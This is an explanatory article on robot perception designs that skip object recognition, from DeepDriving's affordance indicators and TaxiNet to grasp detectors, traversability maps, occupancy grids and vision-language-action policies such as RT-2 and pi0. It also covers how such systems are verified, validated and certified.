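# Robot perception without object recognition: how it is explained, tested and certified

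## What does it mean for a robot to perceive without recognising objects?

Robot perception is the software that turns sensor readings, such as camera images or laser range measurements, into information the robot can act on. Traditionally, this software first recognises objects such as cars, people and lane markings, then builds a description of the scene from them and passes it to a planner, which chooses an action. Some robots skip the recognition step. The software in a self-driving car of this kind may output the distance to the lane edge and the gap to the vehicle in front without listing what is on the road, or it may output steering and braking commands directly. This creates a problem for engineers, safety assessors and regulators, because a common way to check a perception system is to compare its list of objects with what was really there.

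### One scene in three designs

*DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015), a Princeton University study that used a car-racing video game, divided camera-based driving systems into three designs. Suppose a car is following another through a bend and the car in front brakes. Each design would handle this differently.

In mediated perception, a detector draws a box around the car in front and labels it. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next and estimates the car's speed, while other software fits curves to the lane markings. A planner uses the combined description to choose a path and a braking force. A person can inspect the output of each step to check whether the detector drew a box, whether the track shows the car slowing, and whether the software put the car in the right lane. If the robot fails to brake, an investigator has a fair chance of finding the step that went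 wrong first. Chen and colleagues objected that this design does far more processing than driving needs, since few of the detected objects are relevant to the decision. They added that converting a box into a distance introduces further error, and that lane detectors sometimes mistake a guardrail or a crack in the asphalt for a lane marking.

Direct perception, the design they proposed, estimates a few quantities that matter for the action. Each such quantity is an affordance indicator. Theirs number 13: the car's angle to the road, its distances to nearby lane markings, and its distances to the cars ahead in its own and the neighbouring lanes. A short hand-written controller does the rest. It computes steering as

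steering = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width),

where C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. As the gap to the car in front closes, the controller looks for a free lane on the left, then on the right, and slows down if it finds neither. A person can read all 13 numbers, compare them with measured distances, and redo the controller's arithmetic by hand. What stays hidden is why the network put the gap at, say, 18 metres. The list is also closed. None of the 13 numbers records brake lights or closing speed, so the braking in this scene reaches the controller only as a shrinking distance.

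The remaining design maps the image straight to the driving command. Chen and colleagues called it "behavior reflex"; it is now usually called an end-to-end policy. A person can inspect the input image and the steering and braking output, but the design doesn't require any human-defined quantity in between. If the car slows in the bend, the cause might be the brake lights, the curve, a road sign or a shadow. Chen and colleagues also saw a difficulty in training. Behind a slower car, one human driver follows, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right, so nearly identical images are paired with contradictory commands. A network trained with squared error to return a single steering value will tend towards the average of those commands, and averaging a left pass with a right pass steers it into the slower car. This is less of a problem for a network that returns several possible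 paths with a probability for each.

Perception systems for robot arms divide in much the same way. In the MIT course notes *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020) contrasts estimating an object's pose (its position and orientation) with directly estimating whether a particular grasp would work. A grasp-quality network uses the depth image around a candidate grasp to estimate its probability of success, without identifying the object or its pose. Tedrake thinks pose is often the wrong thing to pass from perception to planning, because it is hard to estimate accurately, limits the robot to objects it already has models of, and is often unnecessary.

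"Without recognising objects" means that the design has no step at which the software names the car in front or marks where it is. A network that estimates the distance to that car well must still respond to it somehow. Something like a car detector may have formed inside the network, and only examining the network can show whether one has.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before. In Chen and colleagues' network, the last layer has 13 units, one per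 indicator. The layer before it has 256 units, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

The weights come from training on examples. An algorithm runs the network on an image, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a large collection of images until further training barely reduces the error. For *DeepDriving*, a person drove in the game for 12 hours while software saved screenshots along with the exact distances and angles from the game engine. Nobody writes down what a car looks like or which pixels show a gap, and an engineer can print out every weight and still not know what the network responds to.

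### Gibson, Ullman and the word "direct"

The vocabulary comes from psychology. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface that is level, flat, extended and rigid affords standing. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting. Knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the affordance depends on the body as well as the surface. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Gibson held that perceiving affordances requires no classification. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can perceive what can be done with it whatever they call it.

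Gibson's stronger claim was that animals perceive affordances directly, because the pattern of light reaching the eye already contains the information. He noted that the accelerating growth of an approaching surface's image signals a collision. *Affordance as general value function* (Graves, Günther and Luo, 2020) credits the psychologist Lee with identifying, in 1976, a pattern of this kind that corresponds to time to collision and that a driver can use to control braking. A car of width W at distance Z fills a visual angle of about W/Z. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about Wv/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and gives Z/v, the time until contact at the present closing speed. If the image is growing by a quarter of its size each second, contact is four seconds away, whether the thing ahead is a lorry or a motorcycle and whether or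 not anyone has recognised it.

Gibson accepted that direct perception can fail. A person walks into a closed glass door because the light from it matches the light from an open doorway. A little dirt on the glass would be enough to warn them. A robot that acts on an estimate of free space could make the same mistake, which would appear in the logs as a single distance that was too large.

In *Against Direct Perception*, Ullman (1980) attacked the theory, arguing that perception consists of computations over internal representations. Engineers have found his test for directness the most useful part. As Fouhey, Wang and Gupta (2015) summarise it in *In Defense of the Direct Perception of Affordances*, a process is direct if nobody can break it down further at the chosen level of description. For example, adding two single digits from memory is direct, but adding long numbers is not, because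 it breaks down into single-digit additions. Looking up 3 + 4 is direct even though the brain or circuit does something complicated to retrieve the answer, because that complication belongs to a lower level.

By that test, no neural network is direct at the level of arithmetic, where it breaks down into millions of multiplications, but one can still be direct at the level of named quantities. Fouhey and colleagues base their definition on this distinction. They count a mapping from pixels to an output as direct if it runs forward only, does not reason over its own outputs, and computes no intermediate result, such as object labels or a 3D model, that someone specified in advance and a person could read immediately. Oddly, an end-to-end policy with no readable stage meets this definition all the way from camera to steering wheel, whereas Chen and colleagues' car meets it only as far as the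 13 indicators. Driving research nonetheless uses the term in the narrower sense. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses "direct perception" for networks that turn camera images into high-level quantities, from which the vehicle then makes control decisions.

Robotics therefore kept Gibson's idea that perception should deliver what matters for action, measured relative to the robot's own body and abilities, but dropped his idea that no processing takes place. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (2020), a survey, acknowledges that a robot may have to process its sensor input in some way to identify an affordance at all. Many roboticists also gave up the idea that perception is direct. Graves and colleagues observe that computational models of affordance have tended to centre on the properties of objects, some of them starting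 with object classifiers. A paper with "affordance" in its title may therefore describe mediated perception.

### Acting in a loop, within limits

A robot's actions change what its sensors receive next, which engineers call closed-loop operation. Chen and colleagues' car issued a new command ten times a second and, at its normal 72 km/h, travelled two metres between commands. In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recording and compare the software's output with the right answer. Because the recording is fixed, the gap to a car braking ahead shrinks at the same rate whatever the software commands.

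The difference affects how much harm an error does. In a closed loop, the next command can correct an isolated bad estimate, and Chen and colleagues report that their car drove smoothly despite scattered errors for this reason. Errors can also compound. If the car brakes late, it ends up closer to the vehicle ahead than is usual in its training data, and its estimates there may be worse. The *DeepDriving* driver deliberately left the road and hit other cars while recording so that the training set would include such views.

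Any claim about a robot's performance also depends on the conditions in which it operates. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work, such as places, weather and speeds. The term is not entirely settled. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* gathers wordings from United Nations drafts, in which one proposed footnote confines the ODD to conditions outside the vehicle, while a British comment counts maximum speed as part of it. Chen and colleagues' system has a narrow ODD, limited to roads of one to three lanes, speeds below 80 km/h, and traffic no faster than the car itself. It needs the last condition because its only camera faces forward. After overtaking, the controller waits for a timer to run out and then treats the neighbouring lane as clear, although on a real motorway a faster car could be in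 it.

### Explaining, verifying, validating and certifying

People who ask whether such a system is "understood" or "proven" may want it explained, verified, validated or certified. Explaining a decision means identifying what caused it. Verifying a component means showing that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do or never do. Validating a system means showing that it suits its intended use, which includes checking whether the specification was the right one. An authority certifies a system by examining the evidence and permitting that use.

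A car can pass verification but fail validation, and correctly explaining the failure does not make the car safer. Suppose a manufacturer builds a direct-perception car for daytime motorways. Its engineers prove that the controller brakes whenever the estimated gap falls below a safe limit for the current speed. The proof is sound, so verification has succeeded. Road trials then show that in low winter sun the network estimates the gap at 45 metres when it is really 18. The controller therefore does not brake, as specified, and the car fails validation. An investigator edits the images and correctly concludes that the estimate follows the shadow under the car in front, which low sun stretches out of place.

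The engineers retrain the network on winter images, and long trials across the whole ODD go well. Validation has succeeded as far as trials can show, although nobody now knows what the network's estimate depends on. The authority still refuses approval because the company has no process for collecting incident reports after sale. Yet it might have approved the earlier car if it had reviewed only summer trials.

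A refusal on such grounds is realistic. The United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving requires performance at least equal to a competent human driver's, and UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and monitoring in service. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of it on 30 July, and it will not take effect if more than one-fifth of them object within six months.

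### "Detect every pedestrian"

The lack of an object list causes the most trouble in verification. For an object detector, "detect every pedestrian" means that the output must contain a correctly placed box labelled "pedestrian" for each visible pedestrian within, say, 50 metres, and a tester can count these boxes. The same requirement can't be tested this way on Chen and colleagues' network, because none of its 13 outputs stands for a pedestrian, and all 13 could be exactly right even when someone steps into the lane.

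Engineers can rewrite the requirement around outputs the system does produce. For example, a network that estimates the free distance ahead might have to be within two metres of the true distance to whatever blocks the lane. This improves on the original requirement in one respect, because it covers a fallen mattress that no detector has a label for and excludes a pedestrian on a distant pavement. But somebody has to choose the quantities in advance, and the pedestrian in the previous paragraph shows what happens when they are not sufficient. An end-to-end policy outputs only a command, so the requirement has to constrain that command directly. How hard the car should brake for a pedestrian depends on the car's speed, the grip of the road, the traffic behind and whether there is room to steer round, so the requirement has to define good driving in general.

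An object list does not solve the problem, though. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that even image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense; the ideal is that they agree with the label a human would give. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for a safety architecture for self-driving cars, explains that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no short, explicit statement of which output should follow from which input. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, someone must first define mathematically which arrays of pixels show one, and anyone who could do that would have little need for the network. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem with a direct-perception network that Audi had developed to compute a car's next waypoint and orientation, so they trained an extra component to characterise the input.

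All three designs therefore lack the input side of the specification. An object list at least supplies the output side, in terms a person can check image by image. Direct perception outputs physical quantities instead, which a laser scanner can often check more precisely than a human labeller could. An end-to-end policy has to be checked by how the vehicle drives, unless its designers add a readable output.

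## How do networks estimate what matters for action instead of objects?

A direct-perception network learns from examples that pair sensor data with the quantity the robot needs. Its designers choose that quantity and get correct values for it from a source such as a game engine or the robot's own experience.

### Thirteen numbers for driving

Only one of the 13 indicators in *DeepDriving*, the car's angle to the road, always applies. Seven apply while the car is inside a lane (four distances to markings and three to cars ahead), and the other five apply while it straddles a marking during a lane change. Any indicator except the angle can also take an "inactive" value, for example when there is no lane on the left. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 484,815 screenshots, each only 280 by 210 pixels, from seven tracks.

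The steering rule is steerCmd = C(angle − dist_center/road_width). Here, steering to the left is positive, angle is positive when the car points to the right of the road's direction, and dist_center is positive when the car is left of the lane's centre. If a two-lane road is 8 metres wide and the network estimates that the car is 1.4 metres from its lane's left marking and 2.6 metres from the right one, the car is 0.6 metres left of centre. If it also points 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right, the command is C(0.05 − 0.6/8) = −0.025C, a slight turn to the right. The correction is small because the car is already heading back towards the centre.

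On test tracks with traffic, the network's average error was 0.033 radians for the angle and about 0.16 metres for the distances to the markings of the current lane. In this example, adding 0.033 to the angle changes the command to +0.008C, a slight turn the wrong way. Underestimating the offset by 0.16 metres still leaves a turn to the right. The next command can correct a single error, but if the angle estimate is always 0.033 radians too high on a straight road, the car settles 0.26 metres left of the centre, where the two terms of the rule cancel.

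Behind a slower car, the controller sets a target speed of

v = v_max(1 − exp(−(c/v_max) × dist − d)),

where dist is the gap and the designers tune c and d. With v_max at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), c at 1 per second and d at zero, a 10-metre gap gives 7.9 metres per second and a 15-metre gap gives 10.6. The network's average error for the car ahead in the same lane was 4.7 metres. That average covers cars up to 50 metres away, so the error at 10 metres is probably smaller, but an overestimate of this size would make the car follow noticeably too fast.

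Chen and colleagues judged the car estimates reliable up to 30 metres and noisier from 30 to 60, where a car is a tiny spot in such a small image. They considered 30 metres enough at 72 km/h, and their car drove in the game without collisions, but the traffic there was moving. To stop for a stationary object at that speed, a car braking hard at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres, plus the 2 metres it covers between commands, which is slightly more than the reliable range.

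### How it compared with detectors

Chen and colleagues compared the network with a lane detector from Caltech, using additional trained models to convert the detected markings into the same distances. On a track without traffic, the detector-based system's average errors ranged from 0.9 to 1.7 metres, depending on the indicator, while the network's ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 metres. An error of more than a metre can put a car on the wrong side of a marking. The detector-based system had the advantage of sharper images and conversion models trained on the same track, but Chen and colleagues also called it a relatively weak baseline. They also tested a network that mapped images directly to steering. The car it controlled often hit others in traffic, but the network had trained on only about 80,000 images, so the comparison is only weak evidence about that design in general.

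The gain over a car detector on real roads is less clear. KITTI is a collection of camera images and laser measurements that a car recorded in European towns. Chen and colleagues trained new networks on it to give the position of the nearest car in each of three zones: straight ahead, to the left and to the right. They compared these networks with DPM, a leading car detector of the time, which drew boxes around cars. They converted each box into a distance by assuming flat ground.

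The networks' average position error was 6.30 metres and the detector's was 6.27 when every error was counted. Without a penalty for false positives (reports of a car where there was none), the figures were 4.67 and 5.33. False positives raised the averages because the correct distance for an empty zone was set at 50 metres, so reporting a car at 20 metres counted as a 30-metre error. The scores that include false positives are the better guide to driving, because a false positive makes a real vehicle brake unnecessarily. On those scores, the two methods did about equally well. The test left out cars only partly in view, which the networks handled better. The comparison dates from 2015, however, and matching the DPM detector is not evidence of how the networks would compare with current detectors.

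The KITTI networks also depended on object recognition, although they learned to skip that step themselves. They were trained mostly on images in which KITTI's makers had already labelled the cars and their 3D positions.

The 13 numbers leave out pedestrians, cyclists, red lights and lorries coming out of side roads. Sun, Vianney and Cao (2019), in *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, pointed out that the game had no junctions, pedestrians or traffic lights. They chose seven indicators for ordinary streets, including the distance to the next junction and whether the car is facing the wrong way. To avoid labelling by hand, they matched Google Street View images with OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers. The network therefore learns the map's mistakes. The map does not show traffic cones closing a lane, and where two roads run close together, a small location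 error attaches one road's details to a picture of the other. None of the seven indicators gives the distance to another vehicle, so a car could not drive safely on them alone.

### TaxiNet: two numbers for an aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway on the ground. Boeing developed it for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the design and reports a search in a flight simulator for conditions in which it fails. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes images, and a neural network estimates two numbers from each one. The cross-track error is how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten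 controller turns these numbers into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Several different networks go by this name. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studied one that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has around 100 layers and more than two million weights. The paper used a limit of 2 metres rather than 1.5. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) trained its own version on 40,000 samples from one runway, varying the brightness, contrast and blur to make the network more robust.

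Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, made a much smaller network so that verification software could analyse it quickly. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each image, converted it to grey and divided it into 128 boxes. For each box they kept only the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which presumably preserves the painted lines. They then shifted all the values to a fixed average brightness to help the network cope with changes in lighting. The resulting image of 8 by 16 pixels goes into a network with 32 ReLU units.

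Their controller computes the rudder command as r = 0.015d + 0.008θ, where d is the cross-track position in metres and θ the heading angle in degrees. An aircraft 2 metres off the line and 5 degrees off in heading, both to the same side, gets a command of 0.030 + 0.040 = 0.070. One metre of offset therefore changes the command as much as about 1.9 degrees of heading. The controller in *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that checks networks by random sampling, has different units and the opposite sign (−0.74p − 0.44θ) but a similar ratio, about 1.7 degrees per metre.

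Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations in four cloud conditions, starting the aircraft up to 5 metres off the line and up to 20 degrees off in heading. After 20 seconds it was 0.29 metres from the line on average and 1.02 metres at worst. They warned that a controller that succeeds in normal conditions may still fail, because real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint.

They also noticed that the network's last layer and the steering rule are both linear, so they could merge the two by changing that layer's weights. The merged network is an end-to-end policy that takes an image and outputs a rudder command. It steers exactly as before, but it no longer produces the two numbers that a person could have checked with a tape measure. For a controller this simple, direct perception differs from an end-to-end policy only in keeping a layer whose outputs people can read.

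TaxiNet's two outputs, an offset and an angle, cannot represent a vehicle parked on the runway. Asaadi and colleagues treat obstacles as a separate safety matter and do not consider them. TaxiNet also lacks the "inactive" value of *DeepDriving*, so when a crossing runway hides the markings, it still outputs an offset and an angle, with no indication that they are guesses.

Researchers have kept using TaxiNet because it is small enough to analyse and still has a real task. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses aircraft taxiing as one of its case studies, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing network among its test problems.

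Boeing's later work went back to recognising objects. The company is assessing a taxiing system with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The system is meant to guide an aircraft between places such as the boarding gate and the runway, and its perception software detects and classifies objects and markings. Boeing (2025) reported trials of automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, links the company's demonstrations there to the EASA project. Two numbers are enough to follow a painted line, but the route from gate to runway has other aircraft and ground vehicles on it, which is probably why the newer system recognises objects.

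### Whether a grasp will hold

Robot arms can use a similar shortcut. A grasp detector takes a depth image or a point cloud (a set of 3D points measured on visible surfaces) and outputs possible gripper positions, each with a score. According to Tedrake, one of the earliest successful examples is the method in *Grasp Pose Detection in Point Clouds* (ten Pas, Gualtieri and colleagues, 2017). The software samples several thousand gripper positions near the visible surfaces and keeps those in which the open gripper touches none of the measured points and at least one point lies between the fingers. A small network then scores how likely each position is to give a force-closure grasp, in which the fingers can resist a push or twist in any direction. The software does not need to separate the objects from one another.

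On a real robot, this method picked unfamiliar objects out of dense clutter in 93% of attempts. Many earlier detectors had succeeded 75% to 95% of the time, but with objects that stood alone or in light clutter. Telling the network the object's category improved its classification accuracy by only about another 2%.

In early work, people labeled the training data for such networks by hand, marking good grasp points. Later, some researchers had a robot try grasps and recorded which ones held. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), from the University of California, Berkeley, labeled simulated point clouds using analytic grasp metrics, formulas that calculate how well a grasp should hold. Calculation can supply far more examples than a robot can try, but the labels are only as accurate as the formulas and the simulated shapes.

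Current systems often have one network that proposes grasps and another that checks them. In *GraspGen* (2025), a diffusion model proposes grasps by refining random noise step by step into a gripper position. The checking network trains on these proposals, so it learns to give low scores to the bad grasps that this diffusion model tends to suggest.

Even a good grasp proposal may be out of the arm's reach. *GraspBench* (Basit, Poudel and Shafique, 2026) therefore tested six systems in simulation on four robots, with one object at a time, and counted a success only when the robot lifted the object. GraspGen succeeded in 73.1% of 540 scenarios, the second-best system in 63.5% and the weakest in 33.0%. Proposing more grasps did not help much by itself. The candidate generator associated with ten Pas and colleagues' method averaged over 7,000 candidates per scene and succeeded 44.3% of the time,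 while another system produced about six and succeeded 46.1%.

Success rates on real robots can be much higher than the 73.1% in simulation. *A Cross-view Fusion Framework for Robust 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation* (2026) reports 96% success in clearing small piles of objects that were not in the training data. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. In simulation, Basit and colleagues placed objects on a fixed grid that deliberately extended towards the edges of each robot's workspace, and counted a failure whenever a system returned no grasp. The real-robot test used one arm and 12 objects, and measured success per grasp attempted.

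A grasp score does not measure what happens after the lift. The best grasp on a kitchen knife may be on the blade, and a firm grip on a full cup may tip it over. A person's hand resting among the objects could also get a high score, because a finger is a good shape to grip. The score also does not identify which object the user asked for. When the robot needed to pick up a particular object, ten Pas and colleagues combined their method with an object detector.

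### Ground a robot can cross

The useful quantity for an outdoor robot is often traversability, which *FLINT* (2026) defines as the robot's ability to cross a patch of terrain in an acceptable state. Older software computes slope, step height and roughness from laser or depth data and applies thresholds. It can mistake tall grass for a wall because both rise from the ground.

A newer approach gets its training labels from the robot's own driving. The robot records images as it moves. Software then projects the path the robot took after each image onto that image, marking the pixels where the wheels passed. A network trained on these pixels estimates which other ground is passable, so no person has to label grass or gravel. *STATE-NAV* (2025) lists other signals from the robot's body that can serve as labels, including traction, vibration and energy use.

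A label's meaning depends on how the robot collected it. According to *FLINT*, one kind of label marks a point where a foot landed safely, another marks a stretch the robot drove without crashing, and another marks anything that looks like ground the robot has already crossed. None of these measures danger directly. *STATE-NAV*, which deals with two-legged robots, says that nobody has validated the usual body signals as a measure of the risk of falling.

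The examples are also one-sided, because operators avoid driving robots into hazards such as ditches. The network therefore gets few or no labels for the terrain where a mistake would do the most damage. Unlabelled ground may be hazardous, but *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) notes that some of it is safe, since a robot never has time to cover all the ground it could cross.

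Gibson's point that an affordance depends on the body matters when a network trained on one robot is used on another. A heavy robot that can crush a bush will label bushes as passable, and *FLINT* warns that a smaller robot would inherit that label and get stuck. Most networks of this kind learn from a single vehicle and, according to *DGT-Map* (2026), often need retraining for another.

Recent systems need less computing power and can keep learning in the field. *FLINT* uses one ordinary camera and no graphics processor, and its developers tried it on a wheeled robot in forest and on gravel. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a method that updates itself as the robot drives. In tests on two robots in three environments, it found routes that took less effort than those found by existing methods. Such routes are not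 necessarily safer, because a smooth path along the edge of a drop also takes little effort.

A traversability map cannot mark ground that the robot could cross but should avoid, such as a flower bed or a picnic blanket. If it stores one value per patch, it also cannot show that the robot can go down a bank but not back up. A person lying in long grass may look like grass, and the map has no separate category for people that would let a designer make the robot more cautious around them.

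### Space that something fills

An occupancy grid divides the space around a robot into cells and records the probability that each cell is full. Roboticists have used them since the 1980s. When a laser beam hits a surface, the cells it passed through are probably empty, the cell where it stopped is probably full, and the cells behind remain unknown. The software combines readings by multiplying odds. Suppose a cell starts at even odds and each hit favours "full" by 7 to 3. After three hits the odds are 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. If a later beam passes through the cell and favours "empty" by 6 to 4, the probability drops to about 89%.

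Newer networks estimate occupancy from camera images, even for cells that no camera can currently see. Their training labels can come from laser scans that a vehicle collects as it drives past, which show parts of the scene hidden in a single image. These labels don't require anyone to name objects, but many networks also assign each occupied cell a class such as "car" or "vegetation", which reintroduces recognition.

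An occupancy grid describes a scene much more fully than a handful of indicators does. A grid covering 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres, divided into 40-centimetre cubes, has 640,000 cells. It fits the definition of direct perception only loosely, since it describes the whole scene and leaves a planner to work out what matters. But it can represent an obstacle that nobody anticipated, such as an overturned trailer.

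The usual score for a grid, intersection over union, can hide serious mistakes. It divides the number of cells that are full in both the estimate and the truth by the number that are full in either. If a scene has 5,000 full cells and the network misses only a thin post that fills five of them, it still scores 99.9%, even though the robot could hit the post.

Many hazards leave the cells above the ground empty, including black ice, a red light and a no-entry sign painted on the road. An open manhole does too, unless the software also checks that the ground is there. A full cell does not show what the object will do next or how much a collision would matter. A child at the kerb and a litter bin of the same size can fill the same cells, and a plastic bag blowing across the road can fill as many as a rock.

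## How do end-to-end policies work, and can readable outputs be added?

An end-to-end policy usually learns from recordings of a person doing the task. Each training example pairs sensor data with the steering, path or arm movement the person chose, so nobody has to measure lane distances or mark grasp points.

### From ALVINN to PilotNet

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units. Of the 46 outputs, 45 each stood for a different sharpness of turn, and the van followed the one with the highest activation.

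Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. Training took half an hour, whereas colleagues had spent many months tuning image-processing software by hand to reach a similar standard. The van followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. But at a fork, two groups of outputs could become active at once, and the steering direction often swung between them.

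Pomerleau also tried replacing the laser image with a constant one showing no obstacles, and the driving didn't noticeably change. Although the network had weights for the laser data, its steering on that path hardly depended on the data.

NVIDIA brought the idea to public roads with PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 weights to turn one camera image into a steering command, using the human driver's steering as the only correct answer. They kept only recordings in which the driver stayed in a lane. Such recordings contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the team added views from cameras mounted to the left and right, and artificially shifted and rotated images. They paired each added image with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

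On a typical drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. In simulation, the team counted each human takeover as six seconds of non-autonomous driving. At that rate, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. PilotNet controlled only the steering. In the early road tests, the car's adaptive cruise control set the speed, so PilotNet had no part in braking for the car in front.

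By 2020 NVIDIA's system drove much better. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers with a single camera. The network now output a path and lane boundaries, and a separate controller followed the path. The report also describes problems before a 2017 trade show in Las Vegas, where the team had tuned the car on the demonstration course in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out. When the fencing and banners around the course changed, it failed to stay in its lane, and the team had to retrain it on site. Its steering had evidently come to depend on things beside the track that were unrelated to the lane. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes NVIDIA researchers' own method for finding what the network responded to.

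Bojarski and colleagues defended the lack of readable stages by arguing that interfaces designed by people lose information that later stages need, and that high performance inevitably requires giving up detailed explainability. That is a belief drawn from experience rather than a result, and the readable designs described below are attempts to avoid this trade-off.

### Actions as tokens

Most recent policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models (VLAs). They start from a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. This model generates its answer one token (a word, part of a word or number) at a time, each based on the tokens before it.

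*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents robot actions as text. It describes each arm movement with eight numbers: one for whether the task is finished, three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token. If the range for sideways movement were 10 centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.4 millimetres. The model trained on camera images paired with a question (what should the robot do to carry out this instruction?) and the correct string of tokens. When the robot runs, software turns the model's tokens back into a movement, the arm moves, and the camera takes the next image.

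Because the model gives every bin a probability, it can give high probabilities to both a left and a right turn without averaging them, much as ALVINN could with its 45 outputs. Once it has picked a token for one direction, the later tokens can match that direction.

The coding also limits what the robot can do. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with 7 billion parameters, spreads its bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in its training data. This gives finer control of ordinary movements but leaves no token for an unusually large one, such as pulling the arm quickly away from a person's hand. When RT-2 is controlling a robot, the software permits only valid action tokens. The model therefore always returns a movement, even when it can extract nothing useful from the image.

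Pretraining on web data gives a policy much of its knowledge about objects. When Brohan and colleagues had RT-2 generate reasoning as text before acting, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, although its physical skills were still limited to those in the robot data.

These models are slow for a robot. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on cloud computers and issued one to three commands a second. OpenVLA issues about six on a single high-end graphics card. A method called FAST shortens the string of tokens. *SCALE* (2026) describes FAST as first rewriting a chunk of future movement as a sum of slow and fast waves (the discrete cosine transform). A smooth movement needs only a few of these waves. A second step merges number patterns that often occur together into single tokens, from a vocabulary of 2,048.

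### Actions from noise

The other common design adds a second network, called the action expert, which produces continuous movement. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds an action expert with 300 million parameters to a vision-language model with 3 billion. The model outputs 50 future actions at a time, which is one second of movement at its top rate of 50 commands a second.

The action expert uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. In training, software takes a demonstrated chunk of actions A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

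A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network sees the mixture, the value of τ and the robot's observations, and learns to output the direction from noise to movement, A − ε. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, but their rule for generating actions works only with A − ε.)

To act, the robot starts with fresh noise and repeats

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δv,

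where v is the network's output and δ is 0.1, so the process takes ten steps. Suppose one joint should move by 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. The correct direction is 1.2, each step adds 0.12, and after ten steps the value is 0.8. The large model processes the images only once, and the action expert alone runs ten times.

Flow matching also handles contradictory demonstrations. For example, half the demonstrators might move the arm round a cup on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). At first, the noisy value could have come from either kind of demonstration, so the network's output points towards the average. Once the value has drifted a little to the right, it more likely came from a right-hand demonstration, and the direction turns towards +1. Most runs therefore finish near −1 or +1, and few finish in the middle, where the cup is.

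The same image can therefore produce different movements on different runs, so an investigator needs the noise as well as the image to reproduce a failure. The investigator also has more of the network to examine. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that a token-based model computes its action from its last layer, while an action expert can draw on intermediate layers throughout the vision-language model.

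A robot executing a chunk also acts on an old image. If it carries out 25 of the 50 actions before looking again, it moves for half a second without responding to anything new. The repeated steps also take time, so *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recent actions instead of noise.

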